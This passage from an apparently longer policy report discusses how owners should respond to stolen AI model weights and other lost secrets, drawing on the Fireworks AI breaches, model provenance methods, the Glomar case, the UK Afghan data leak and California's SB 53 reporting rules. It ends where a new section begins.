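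Knowledge that the model never learned is harder for a thief to add. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained poor at the subject even after retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The developer has to remove the text before training, so this method cannot protect a model that has already been stolen.

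The assessors should also compare the stolen model with models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3. If it is no more capable than these, a criminal gains little new ability from it, even if the theft costs the owner a lot of money. The danger to others is greatest when the stolen model can do something that no public model can.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. It initially reported no evidence that the intruders had reached any models, but a month later it said they had reached some incomplete ones.

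In the first intrusion, somebody used Fireworks' internal credentials to get into a limited number of customer accounts. The intruder was after environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and keys) for jobs that evaluate models. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered the intrusion on 6 October and published a bulletin on 9 October. Fireworks said then that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data, personal information or traffic.

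The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. On 24 October, a day after the provider's security failed, the intruder reached those machines and ran a program that exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day. It said that from 25 October it saw no further successful unauthorized access to the platform customers use.

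| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the first intrusion |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first account and alerts Uber |
| 13 October | Uber establishes that the intruder accessed personal information |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines |
| 29 October | A tampered program appears on Cursor's marketplace |
| 2 November | Fireworks alerts Notion |
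| 9 November | Fireworks reports access to datasets and incomplete models |

Fireworks said in its 9 November update that it had known only about stolen secrets when it published its first bulletin. It had since found "impacts to account and billing information" and, for a limited set of accounts, to "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models", according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The company still had no evidence that the intruders had seen prompts or replies, which its main services don't store by default.

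The accounts differ on which intrusion reached the models. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, links the models to the first intrusion. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes only the second and lists model weights among the exposed data. "Incomplete" is also ambiguous. It could describe a model halfway through training, which may work quite well, or a file with missing pieces, which may not work at all. "Impact" could mean that somebody copied the weights or only that somebody could have. Under the military rules for cipher keys, the weights could still have been judged compromised despite that uncertainty.

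Fireworks said that a well-known criminal group carried out the attack for money (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The company described the breaches as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. The attackers were therefore probably after keys, and the weights may have been incidental.

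Fireworks hired investigators from Palo Alto Networks, notified the police and replaced credentials. It also suspended some dataset upload and download features and moved some training to an isolated environment. These are sensible ways to prevent more copying, but they don't affect any weights already taken.

### How the damage reached Uber, Notion and Cursor

Uber learned of the first intrusion on 9 October and cut its data connections to Fireworks. Four days later it found that the intruder had accessed personal information, according to da Costa's *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor*. The data included driver's licence details of 7,870 people in three states, according to notices described in Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. Inc. Russia puts the total number of drivers notified at almost 150,000.

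Uber therefore knew 27 days before Fireworks published its wider account that the breach involved more than keys. Fireworks may not have had Uber's findings, and it was right to publish something early. But "no evidence" of access to models can mean that investigators checked and found nothing, or that they hadn't checked yet. Other customers could have judged their own risk better if Fireworks had said which it was.

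Fireworks told Notion, which makes workplace software, about the intrusion on 2 November. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Notion first believed that the intruder had reached only artificial test data, and the next day it disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its files there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved. Two days later Notion confirmed that the intruder had obtained conversations between users and its AI assistant.

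*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the conversations came from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces, and that Notion couldn't connect most of them to particular customers. Any passwords users had typed into a conversation were still in the text. Deleting the files so soon was risky, because investigators might have needed them to work out whom to warn. It is safer to save a protected copy first, as Notion or Fireworks may have done.

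Cursor, a SpaceX-owned maker of programming tools, suffered the most complicated attack. It had given Fireworks a key to a store of shared data, and the intruder used the key to copy old records of programmers' sessions. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that some of the records contained credentials that opened other Cursor systems.

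Cursor noticed the activity, disabled the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed. But the intruder already had another credential that could publish programs on Cursor's marketplace, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. On 29 October the intruder used it to publish a tampered version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Cursor said this version stayed up for about 11 hours and affected up to 5,000 users, though a key step in setting up remote access would have failed on most machines (CNA, *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*).

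Besides replacing the first stolen key, Cursor therefore had to find every credential in the data that the key opened, then every credential in the systems that those credentials opened. A model developer needs to do the same after a theft, or the thief may return and steal the next model.

The theft of a leading laboratory's best model would give the thief more. Fireworks specialises in running open models, so many of its customers' private models are probably adaptations of ones that anyone can download, and a thief who takes one gains mainly the customer's adjustments. A laboratory's best closed model has no public original, so the thief would gain all of its abilities. The thief would also be more likely to be a state that had planned the operation and did not intend to sell access or demand a ransom.

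### Three earlier leaks

In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, a company that sold AI-generated stories and pictures, and its source code and models soon appeared online. Enthusiasts ran the image model, an adaptation of the public model Stable Diffusion, at home and merged it into other public models. After that, even a perfect search for the original file would have missed the merged models.

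Meta announced its Llama model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had GitHub remove a tool for downloading the model, but people could still pass the files directly between their computers. Volunteers soon wrote software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model and said a customer's employee had leaked it. He said the copy carried a watermark but did not say whether this had helped Mistral trace it.

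None of the owners got its model back. The consequences were limited because the models weren't especially dangerous and better ones soon appeared. Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023. The owners learned of the leaks because people published the files, but a state that steals a model for its own use has no reason to publish it.

### Watermarks that show which copy leaked

If a suspect model turns up, the owner may want to prove where it came from. A forensic watermark can identify which copy it is, provided the owner put a different mark in each copy before handing it out. Researchers often call these inserted marks fingerprints as well.

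In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues train a model to give particular answers to secret questions. For each question, they choose a word just outside the group that the model would be likely to use in its reply. The word is unusual enough to serve as evidence but close enough to normal behaviour that learning it does little harm. They teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 24,576 of these pairs without making it noticeably worse at other tasks.

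To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the secret questions and counts the expected answers. The error rates depend on how many questions the owner asks and how many matches it requires. Suppose an unrelated model gives the expected answer 5 per cent of the time, and further training has removed half the marks from a stolen copy. If the owner asks 100 questions and requires 30 matches, the test will identify the stolen copy more than 99.9 per cent of the time. It will wrongly flag an unrelated model less than once in a trillion tests, assuming that the model's answers are independent. These rates are invented, but they show why it helps to have many marks.

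The marks in the study survived ordinary further training, but deliberate removal is a more serious problem. In a later paper, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues defeated the identification tests of all ten recent schemes they attacked, while keeping the models useful. A thief who runs the model also controls the software around it, so they can alter or block suspicious replies without changing the weights.

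If a suspect model lacks the developer's watermark, that is weak evidence that it wasn't made from the stolen weights. A matching watermark is much stronger evidence that it was, but it won't show which server the thief copied if all the developer's servers hold identical weights.

### Fingerprints that are already in the model

A fingerprint requires no preparation by the owner. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that relies on training starting from random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small calculating units, whose order depends on that random start. There is no reason to expect the 17th unit in one model to resemble the 17th in another that was trained separately, but the units will usually still correspond if one model is a retrained copy of the other.

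The test measures how closely the units match in their existing order. It then shuffles one model's units many times and measures the match after each shuffle. If *b* of *T* shuffles match at least as well as the original order, the probability of a match this good arising by chance is (1 + *b*)/(1 + *T*). If none of 99 shuffles matches as well, that probability is 1 in 100. The owner can use more shuffles if it needs a lower false-alarm rate.

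The researchers tried these tests on 210 pairs of public models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked when one model had gone through extensive further training. A thief could defeat these tests by shuffling the model's units, which can be done without changing how the model behaves. The researchers designed a second test that first matches up the two models' units. It still worked after such changes, and even after individual layers were retrained from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact false-alarm rate.

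These tests require the suspect model's weights, so they suit a file on a public website or a server that the police have seized. If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the owner needs another method, such as the one in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), by Kuditipudi and colleagues. Models tend to memorize text better when it appears late in training, so the owner checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to passages that came later in the owner's own randomly ordered training data.

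Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 retrained versions of public models. In all but six, a result as strong as the one they found would occur by chance no more than about once in 100 million tests. The method requires estimating the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to text, which many online services don't reveal. The owner also has to keep an exact record of the order of the training data.

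Such evidence can help a developer in court or a government deciding whether to impose sanctions. It shows that one model came from another but not who stole the weights, since the company running the suspect model may have downloaded it from somebody else.

### Takedowns and refusal of computing power

A takedown request can remove a public copy of a model, just as Meta's request removed the downloading tool. The legal basis for such a request is uncertain, because American copyright protects only human authorship and a training program sets the weights. Many websites will probably remove a file they know is stolen before a court settles the question. They can search for exact copies by hash, but a thief can change the hash by altering one number in the file.

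When criminals threaten to publish a stolen model, quick takedowns of any posted copies are worth attempting because they make the model harder to find. This reduces casual misuse but won't stop a determined person who knows where to look. Takedowns do almost nothing against a state, which can keep the model on its own machines.

Refusing to rent computers to the thief is a stronger measure in principle, but criminals already steal computing services. Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims, according to Greig. At list prices, one such day would more than pay for a month's use of 24 chips, which is $52,000. Cloud companies therefore need to watch for hijacked accounts as well as suspicious new customers. Doing so may force a criminal group to keep moving the model, which slows the group down and gives investigators more chances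 to find it.

A state with its own data centres can run a stolen model even if cloud companies refuse to host it. If it had 10,000 suitable chips to spare, it could run more than 400 copies of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model at once, and each could handle many requests. Restrictions on chip sales may limit how widely the state uses the model, but they are unlikely to prevent a few well-chosen uses, such as searching an enemy's software for flaws.

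### Sanctions

Sanctions can freeze a thief's property and stop others from doing business with it. An American law that took effect in January 2023 requires the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. The law could apply to a foreign company that uses stolen weights even if someone else stole them.

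Sanctions are likely to work best against a company that wants foreign customers, banks or suppliers. Anonymous criminals have less to lose, although sanctions may deter people from selling them services. A hostile state may decide that the weights are worth being sanctioned for. The United States sanctioned North Korea's Lazarus hacking group in 2019, but the FBI has since blamed TraderTraitor, a related North Korean group, for stealing more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to UA.News.

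### Warning defenders while there is time

The other measures are meant to limit what the thief does. A developer can also help the likely victims prepare, which doesn't require identifying the thief or finding the stolen file. This seems the most useful response when the thief is a state, and it is valuable against criminals too.

The developer has an advantage because it still has the model. If the thief might use the model to find software flaws, the developer can run its own copy on the same software and report the flaws first. If one run has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, thirty independent runs have about a 96 per cent chance of finding it at least once. A developer with more computers than the thief can therefore expect to find many of the same flaws sooner.

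This advantage shrinks if the thief trains the model further or knows more about a target's software. Many people may also be slow to install patches, as happened with EternalBlue, and an AI model could expose hundreds of flaws at once. The developer should start with software that is widely used, reachable from the internet and quick to update.

Biological dangers take longer to address. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and orders more carefully, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks, but there is no equivalent of a software patch for a disease. As soon as the developer suspects a theft, it should therefore tell the government which dangerous tasks the model can help with, even if it isn't yet sure the thief has the whole file.

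## Silence, cover stories and public admission

An owner that warns the likely victims of a loss has to admit the loss, at least to them. It may hesitate because a warning sent to thousands of people will probably reach the adversary too. It could instead say nothing, give a false explanation, refuse to answer questions, or privately warn only a few people.

### Who knows what

Silence can help the owner of a lost asset while whoever holds it doesn't know what it is. It can also let investigators watch a thief who believes nobody has noticed the theft and keeps using the same route into a network.

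| | Holder thinks nobody has noticed | Holder knows the owner has noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Holder doesn't know what it has | Say nothing and try to recover it quietly. Risk: a hurried search shows that it is valuable | Ask for it back as ordinary lost property. Risk: the request sounds too urgent |
| Holder knows what it has | Say nothing for a short time, while replacing keys and watching the thief. Risk: people stay in danger without knowing it | Admit what the holder already knows and warn the people affected. Risk: other adversaries learn of the opportunity |

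The table covers only the owner and the holder, but the danger to other people often decides whether the owner should announce the loss. Let *a* be the chance that an adversary gets and uses the secret if the owner stays silent, *b* the higher chance if the owner announces the loss, and *m* the share of the harm that people can avoid once they know. An announcement does less harm than silence if *b*(1 − *m*) is smaller than *a*. If *a* is 20 per cent and *b* is 60 per cent (invented figures), an announcement is less harmful only if people can avoid more than two-thirds of the harm.

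Customers whose passwords have leaked can avoid nearly all the harm by changing them, so the company should tell them. Informants in a country they can't leave may be able to do very little to protect themselves until somebody helps them get out. If the truth will come out anyway, silence avoids little of the damage that an announcement would cause, so an announcement is better even if it helps people only slightly.

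A private warning can be better than silence or public admission if a few people can fix the problem for everyone else. The NSA's warning to Microsoft about EternalBlue let the company prepare a patch before most attackers knew about the flaw.

A cover story is riskier than silence because somebody may be able to disprove it, as Khrushchev did when he produced the U-2's pilot. It is more likely to work if nobody has evidence against it and it explains what outsiders can see. The CIA kept up such a story for several years about a ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*.

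### The *Glomar Explorer*

In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the North Pacific with 98 men aboard. The Soviet navy searched for it without success. The US Navy found the wreck later that year, about 16,500 feet down, and the CIA decided to raise it. The Americans needed to keep the submarine's owner, the Soviet Union, from learning that anyone had found it.

The CIA had a very large ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Its cover story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes planned to mine metal-rich lumps from the seabed. This explained the heavy lifting gear and the long stays in one place, and Hughes was so well known for secrecy that his refusal to discuss the project seemed normal. Soviet vessels watched the ship while it worked over the wreck in the summer of 1974 but didn't interfere. Much of the submarine broke away during the lift, but the CIA recovered a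 section containing the bodies of six sailors.

In February 1975 the Los Angeles Times published a partly inaccurate account of the project. CIA director William Colby persuaded other editors to hold their stories, but the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the news on 18 March. Colby then advised President Ford not to confirm anything. He mentioned the U-2 affair and argued that an official admission would pressure the Soviet government to respond. Ford agreed. The Soviet leaders, who had lost a submarine and failed to find it, also avoided a public quarrel.

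This official silence hid very little from the Soviet government, which sent a ship to the site. The Americans gave up their plan to go back for the rest of the submarine. But the silence let both governments avoid a confrontation that neither seems to have wanted. An owner may therefore have reason not to confirm what newspapers have already reported, if confirmation would force another government to act.

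### The court case and the "Glomar response"

Harriet Phillippi, a Rolling Stone journalist, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the CIA for its records about persuading editors to hold the story. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any. Refusing to release the records would have confirmed that they existed, and therefore that the CIA had a connection with the ship.

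Phillippi sued. A lower court accepted the CIA's position after reading a secret government statement that her lawyers were not allowed to see. In November 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that before a judge relied on secret evidence, the agency must explain its reasons in public as fully as it could and let her challenge them. The court did not forbid the reply itself. The government later dropped it in her case, acknowledged that it had such records and released some of them. American agencies have continued to use the reply, which lawyers call the "Glomar response", ever since.

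Refusing to answer protects a secret only if the agency also refuses when it has nothing to hide. Suppose that 10 per cent of the questions it receives concern a real secret and that it refuses to answer all of these. If it also refuses to answer every other question, the questioner learns nothing from a refusal, and the chance that the question concerns a real secret stays at 10 per cent. If it refuses to answer only one in five of the others, that chance rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 per cent. If it truthfully answers "no" to all the others, a refusal confirms the secret.

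To keep its refusals consistent, the agency has to withhold reassuring answers as well as damaging ones, which can make people suspect it of things it hasn't done. Senior officials can also undermine the policy by talking. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records about drone strikes, because President Obama and other officials had already discussed such strikes in public.

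### Nuclear accidents: a disclosure decided in advance

The US government normally neither confirms nor denies that there are nuclear weapons at a particular place. It needs to give the same answer for every place, because otherwise an adversary could ask about one base after another and work out from the refusals where the weapons are.

Refusing to confirm the presence of nuclear weapons can be dangerous after an accident. In September 1980 a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, killing one airman and throwing the nuclear warhead clear. The Air Force still refused to confirm that the missile had carried a warhead, although nearby residents and local officials urgently wanted to know. At Palomares, the government had taken more than six weeks to acknowledge that a bomb was missing.

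The Defense Department's public affairs guidance for nuclear accidents contains two exceptions to the policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. Inside the United States, the military commander at the scene must confirm that a weapon is present if public safety requires it, and must tell the local authorities if people may be in danger. The commander may also confirm or deny its presence to prevent widespread alarm, and should tell the Pentagon beforehand or as soon as possible afterwards. For an accident abroad, the guidance calls for coordinating with the host government through the American ambassador.

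This rule settles whether people's safety is worth more than the secret, the hardest part of the decision, before anyone is under pressure. The commander only has to judge whether people are in danger. The rule also does little harm to the general policy, because the exception depends on an accident, not on whether the government finds the answer convenient. A commander could still misjudge the danger, or hesitate to use the authority without calling Washington first.

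### The leaked list of Afghan applicants

The British Ministry of Defence (MoD) had no comparable rule when it discovered in 2023 that it had lost a list of Afghans who wanted to move to Britain. Many feared revenge because they had worked with British forces before the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. The ministry ran the main relocation scheme, the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy (ARAP).

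On 22 February 2022 a defence official emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the government to help verify applicants' identities. The file appeared to cover about 150 people, but it also contained hidden data. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) gives its full size as 33,345 lines on 18,700 applicants. The lines held names, contact details and, in some cases, information about relatives. The file also named some members of Parliament, military officers and officials, and BBC News' *Government unable to calculate Afghan data breach cost, watchdog says* (2025) reports that these included members of the special forces.

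This simple mistake should have been easy to prevent. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had published advice on hidden spreadsheet data since at least 2015, and in September 2021 the ministry had already exposed applicants' email addresses to one another. *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs* (UK Defence Journal, 2026) quotes the House of Commons Defence Committee as concluding that the leak was a "foreseeable systemic failure" caused by unsuitable tools, weak procedures and poor training.

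The ministry didn't notice for 18 months, until it learned on 14 August 2023 that an anonymous user had posted the details of ten people from the list on Facebook. The user claimed to have 33,000 lines of data, according to *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a summary of the Defence Committee's findings by the American resettlement organisation AfghanEvac. Two journalists also contacted the ministry. A woman who helped Afghans with their applications tried to raise the alarm, but caseworkers in Pakistan told her there was no cause for concern.

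Within days, the ministry asked Facebook to remove the posts and informed the police and the regulator. The government tried to warn applicants in Pakistan but not most others, because it feared a wider warning would spread the list.

### An order that nobody could mention

On 25 August 2023 the Defence Secretary decided to ask the High Court for an injunction against reporting the loss. Newspapers may be able to report that an ordinary injunction exists, and readers can then guess that the government is hiding something. On 1 September the court went further than the ministry had originally asked and granted a super-injunction, which also banned any mention of the order itself. The judge accepted the ministry's assessment that the Taliban would very probably obtain the data if the loss became widely known.

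Lebanon24's *فشل متوقع.. تحقيق يكشف فضيحة تسريب بيانات 18.5 ألف أفغاني*, which credits the BBC, reports that officials had expected the order to last four months. It lasted more than 22 months. In May 2024 the High Court ruled that it should end, and the judge objected that the government was making decisions about thousands of lives and very large sums of money without public debate. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 26 June, eight days before a general election brought in a new government.

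The new government kept the order in place for another year. Eliot Wilson points out in The Spectator that this was longer than it had lasted under the previous Defence Secretary, Grant Shapps. One party's wish to avoid embarrassment therefore can't be the only reason for the secrecy.

Meanwhile, ministers had created a secret relocation scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, for people on the list who did not qualify under ARAP but seemed to be in the most danger. Its planned size grew quickly.

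| Date | Main applicants | Including families |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | About 200 | About 1,600 |
| March 2024 | About 2,300 | About 13,800 |
| October 2024 | About 3,000 | About 24,000 |
| July 2025, when the scheme closed | 1,531 | 7,355 |

The last row counts the people whom the ministry offered a place or expected to qualify. Another 3,185 applicants on the list had received offers through ARAP, for which they would have qualified even without the leak. The ministry sent the first letters under the secret scheme in April 2024, eight months after it discovered the loss, so most of the people it considered in greatest danger spent that time with neither a warning nor an offer.

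In January 2025 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, commissioned an outside review from Paul Rimmer, a retired intelligence official. After reading it, Healey closed the scheme and asked the court to lift the order. The judge lifted it on 15 July 2025, and Healey told Parliament the same day.

### How dangerous the list was

Rimmer (2025), in *The Independent Policy Review*, concluded that the list was unlikely to greatly change the danger to the people on it. He found no clear evidence that the Taliban had it. The Taliban had inherited much better records from the previous government, including fingerprints and other biometric data, employees' files, and a military and police pay system with about half a million records. In close-knit communities, neighbours often knew who had worked for foreigners anyway.

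Rimmer did not claim that these people were safe. The UN had recorded 800 human rights violations against former officials and soldiers between August 2021 and June 2023. An Afghan human rights group counted 91 unlawful killings of former government employees and their relatives in 2024, up from 83 in 2023. But he found it very difficult to establish why particular people had died. He thought the Taliban were by then more interested in people who might resist them than in those who had worked for the other side.

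His argument is strongest for Afghan soldiers and police, whose names were certainly on the old government's payroll. It may be weaker for people the British employed directly, because their employment records may not have been in Afghan files. Even a list that reveals little new about most people could identify a few who had hidden their past.

The evidence was also limited, partly by the secrecy. Rimmer relied heavily on interviews and often on anecdotes, and could not appeal openly for information. According to AfghanEvac, the Defence Committee found his review coherent and independent, but only one of his sources had described a materially different threat. The committee itself heard from more people who believed the Taliban were still targeting Afghans associated with Britain, perhaps increasingly. It declined to treat his review as conclusive, which seems right, although the review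 was still much better evidence than the ministry's 2023 assumption that a leaked list would lead to reprisals.

Rimmer also thought the government might have made the list more valuable by going to such lengths to protect it. An adversary that hears of an unprecedented court order and a secret evacuation will assume that the data is important. Secrecy therefore became riskier as the scheme grew, because the eventual announcement would be more dramatic. An immediate announcement might still not have been safer, since Rimmer agreed that publicity would attract the Taliban's interest.

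### What the secrecy cost

The ministry estimated that relocating people through the secret scheme would cost about £850 million, of which it had spent about £400 million by July 2025. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, could not confirm these figures. The ministry had not recorded the scheme's costs separately, and said this was to comply with the court order. The ministry also estimated the cost at £128,000 per person. For 7,355 people, that comes to about £940 million, so the two estimates don't quite match unless the ministry expected some of them not to come.

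These sums exclude compensation and legal costs. The government's lawyers had charged £2.5 million by August 2025, and about 1,000 people had begun legal action against the ministry by the following summer, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UK defence committee blames MoD for leak of 25000 Afghans data* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026) puts the estimated cost of all Afghan resettlement from 2021 to 2033 at £5.7 billion, most of which is unrelated to the leak.

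Secrecy made bad decisions about the new scheme harder to spot, though it did not cause all the spending, since an openly run scheme would also have had to house people. EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach, says MOD 'should never have been* quotes the Defence Committee's explanation that the MoD had the strongest reason to bring people to Britain, while other departments and local councils controlled much of the housing, immigration processing and support. Outsiders who might have questioned this arrangement didn't know about it.

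In November 2023 the High Court noted that its order did not restrict what members could say in Parliament, but ministers decided not to tell them about the loss, on the grounds that publicity would help the Taliban find the list. The ministry also left the loss out of its 2023-24 annual report. The Public Accounts Committee's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) criticised the ministry for withholding information from both Parliament and the auditors.

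Lebanon24 also reports that Shapps had opposed telling Healey, then the opposition's defence spokesman. Healey later told the Commons that another minister had briefed him in December 2023, and that he was served with the injunction at the start of the meeting. He therefore knew about the leak but couldn't raise it publicly, so the briefing gave Parliament almost no protection.

The regulator knew about the loss from the first week but decided that it could not run its own investigation, because of the court order and because much of the material was secret. It reviewed the ministry's internal inquiry instead. An MP later dismissed this review as little more than a few unrecorded meetings, according to The Independent's *'A few unrecorded meetings and a handshake'* (2025).

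### Telling the people on the list

The government finally notified the people affected on 15 July 2025, in English, Dari and Pashto, and estimated that the message reached 96 per cent of them. But it had closed ARAP to new applicants two weeks earlier, so many learned of the danger just after losing the chance to apply for relocation.

The message did not specify which of a person's details had leaked, or whether the file named their relatives. An interpreter might change a leaked telephone number, but move his family if his address had leaked. Helpline staff spoke only English and could not tell callers whether they were on the list. The woman who had tried to raise the alarm in 2023 received more than 5,000 messages that day. In a later survey of 231 people whose data had leaked, 38 per cent found the security advice helpful and 63 per cent thought the government had taken too long to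 tell them.

The Defence Committee concluded that officials had treated the notification as a publicity exercise when their main concern should have been people's safety. The criticism is more serious because officials had almost two years to prepare. An owner that keeps a dangerous secret should have a warning for the people at risk ready from the first week, since a journalist abroad or another Facebook post could reveal it suddenly.

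### Was the government right to keep it secret?

The case for secrecy was strong at first. The ministry knew that an anonymous person had the list and had shown ten entries to a Facebook group, but it had no evidence that the Taliban had the rest. An announcement would have alerted the Taliban to the list, and most of the people on it couldn't have left Afghanistan quickly. In the earlier formula, *b* was probably well above *a*, and *m* was small. Ministers would also have been blamed for any deaths that followed an early announcement, and they could not have known in 2023 what Rimmer would find in 2025.

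The case against secrecy grew stronger with time. People on the list might have changed their telephone numbers, moved house or deleted messages from British officers, but the government denied them that choice by not telling them about the leak. Knowledge of the leak was spreading anyway. Before the court lifted the order, one law firm already had 667 clients who believed the leak had affected them, including 154 in Afghanistan. Once a government has an assessment that many people could die, few officials will want to be responsible for relaxing the precautions.

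Defence Intelligence, the ministry's own intelligence service, formally reviewed its threat assessment in September 2024, but the order and the scheme continued. They ended only after an outsider had reviewed the whole policy, which the committee concluded should have happened much sooner. Some of the evidence Rimmer used, including the UN's figures and reports about the Taliban's access to the old government's records, was already available in 2023.

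If the list added little to the danger, as Rimmer believed, *a* and *b* matter much less, because both multiply a small harm. The main consideration is then the harm secrecy does to Parliament, the public and the people waiting for help. The government could not know this when it first went to court, but it had a duty to keep checking.

In the Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (30 July 2026), MPs accepted that a short period of secrecy about the Afghan data breach might have been justified. They objected to how long the secrecy lasted and to the lack of outside scrutiny, and asked future governments not to treat the case as a precedent. The Ministry of Defence replied that it was learning lessons and had already improved its data protection and management, according to Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*.

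The Defence Committee's *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay, secrecy and flawed* also criticised the habit of refusing to comment on anything connected with the special forces. It accepted the need to protect their operations, but not a refusal to discuss how officials handled applications or data. This distinction is sensible, because admitting that somebody mishandled a spreadsheet does not weaken a policy of never confirming or denying operations.

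### When temporary secrecy is defensible

Secrecy should have a purpose that the owner can achieve, such as moving the 150 people in most danger. Officials can report their progress towards that goal and tell whether they have met it. Keeping the secret until they know that the Taliban don't have the list is not an achievable goal, because nobody can prove that every copy has gone. Rimmer made this point about the Afghan data.

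The silence should also end on a fixed date unless the owner can justify an extension. The four months that officials originally expected would have been a reasonable first period. Someone not running the relocation scheme should then have reassessed the danger, and the ministry should have had to show what another few months would achieve. The courts reviewed the order several times, but they depended largely on the government's evidence about the threat, and their job was to rule on the injunction, not to manage the spending.

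Somebody outside the department must also know the secret and have enough power to act on it. That person needs the relevant papers and permission to discuss them with colleagues who can challenge the policy. The Defence Committee wants published rules on when governments may seek such injunctions, including regular reassessment, early outside challenge and a minimum standard for informing Parliament. The Public Accounts Committee has asked the ministry to agree on how it will keep the committee and the auditors informed in a similar case. The auditors could then check a secret scheme's costs under a code name, without publishing the figures until the secrecy ends.

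Telling a few MPs and auditors who were used to handling secrets would have added little to the risk of a leak. Each additional person does increase that risk, which is the usual objection, but lawyers, judges, officials in several departments and eight media organisations already knew about the Afghan data. Ministers didn't tell Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee either, although it already existed to handle this kind of material.

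## Legal duties to report, and how AI companies have disclosed incidents

A company that discovers a theft of model weights may be able to keep it secret without asking anyone, whereas the British government needed a court order to keep the Afghan leak out of the newspapers. As of December 2026, the main American reporting laws either don't cover a theft that has injured nobody, apply only to some companies, or have not taken effect. The European Union comes closest to requiring a prompt report, but only through a voluntary code.

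### California's injury condition

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, including copying them, is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer doesn't have to report a theft that has hurt nobody, however dangerous the model.

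SB 53 also requires developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's wording, a theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured somebody. If a thief is about to use a stolen model in an attack, the 24-hour rule can therefore apply only if the theft has already caused an injury and there is a danger of more.

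A developer could also have to report harm done with a stolen model if a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals used a stolen model to take more than $1 billion from bank accounts but checked each step themselves, the developer would probably not have to report it.

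Lawmakers chose the injury condition deliberately. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The condition fits badly with the law's stated purpose. The California Legislature declared that timely reports were essential for telling public authorities about emerging risks. When weights are stolen, the report comes after the first injury, too late to warn that victim. The developer may never learn of the injury, because it can't see what a thief does with a private copy.

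Other parts of SB 53 also apply after a theft. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights. If the company promises in its framework to tell the government about any theft of weights, the state can fine it for breaking that promise. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company can probably stay silent about a theft, but it would take a legal risk by announcing that its most dangerous model was safely under its control.

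SB 53 also protects some employees who report concerns outside the company. A security engineer whose job includes managing these incidents may go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The government could therefore learn about a theft that the company had no duty to report.

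### New York shortened the deadline but kept the condition

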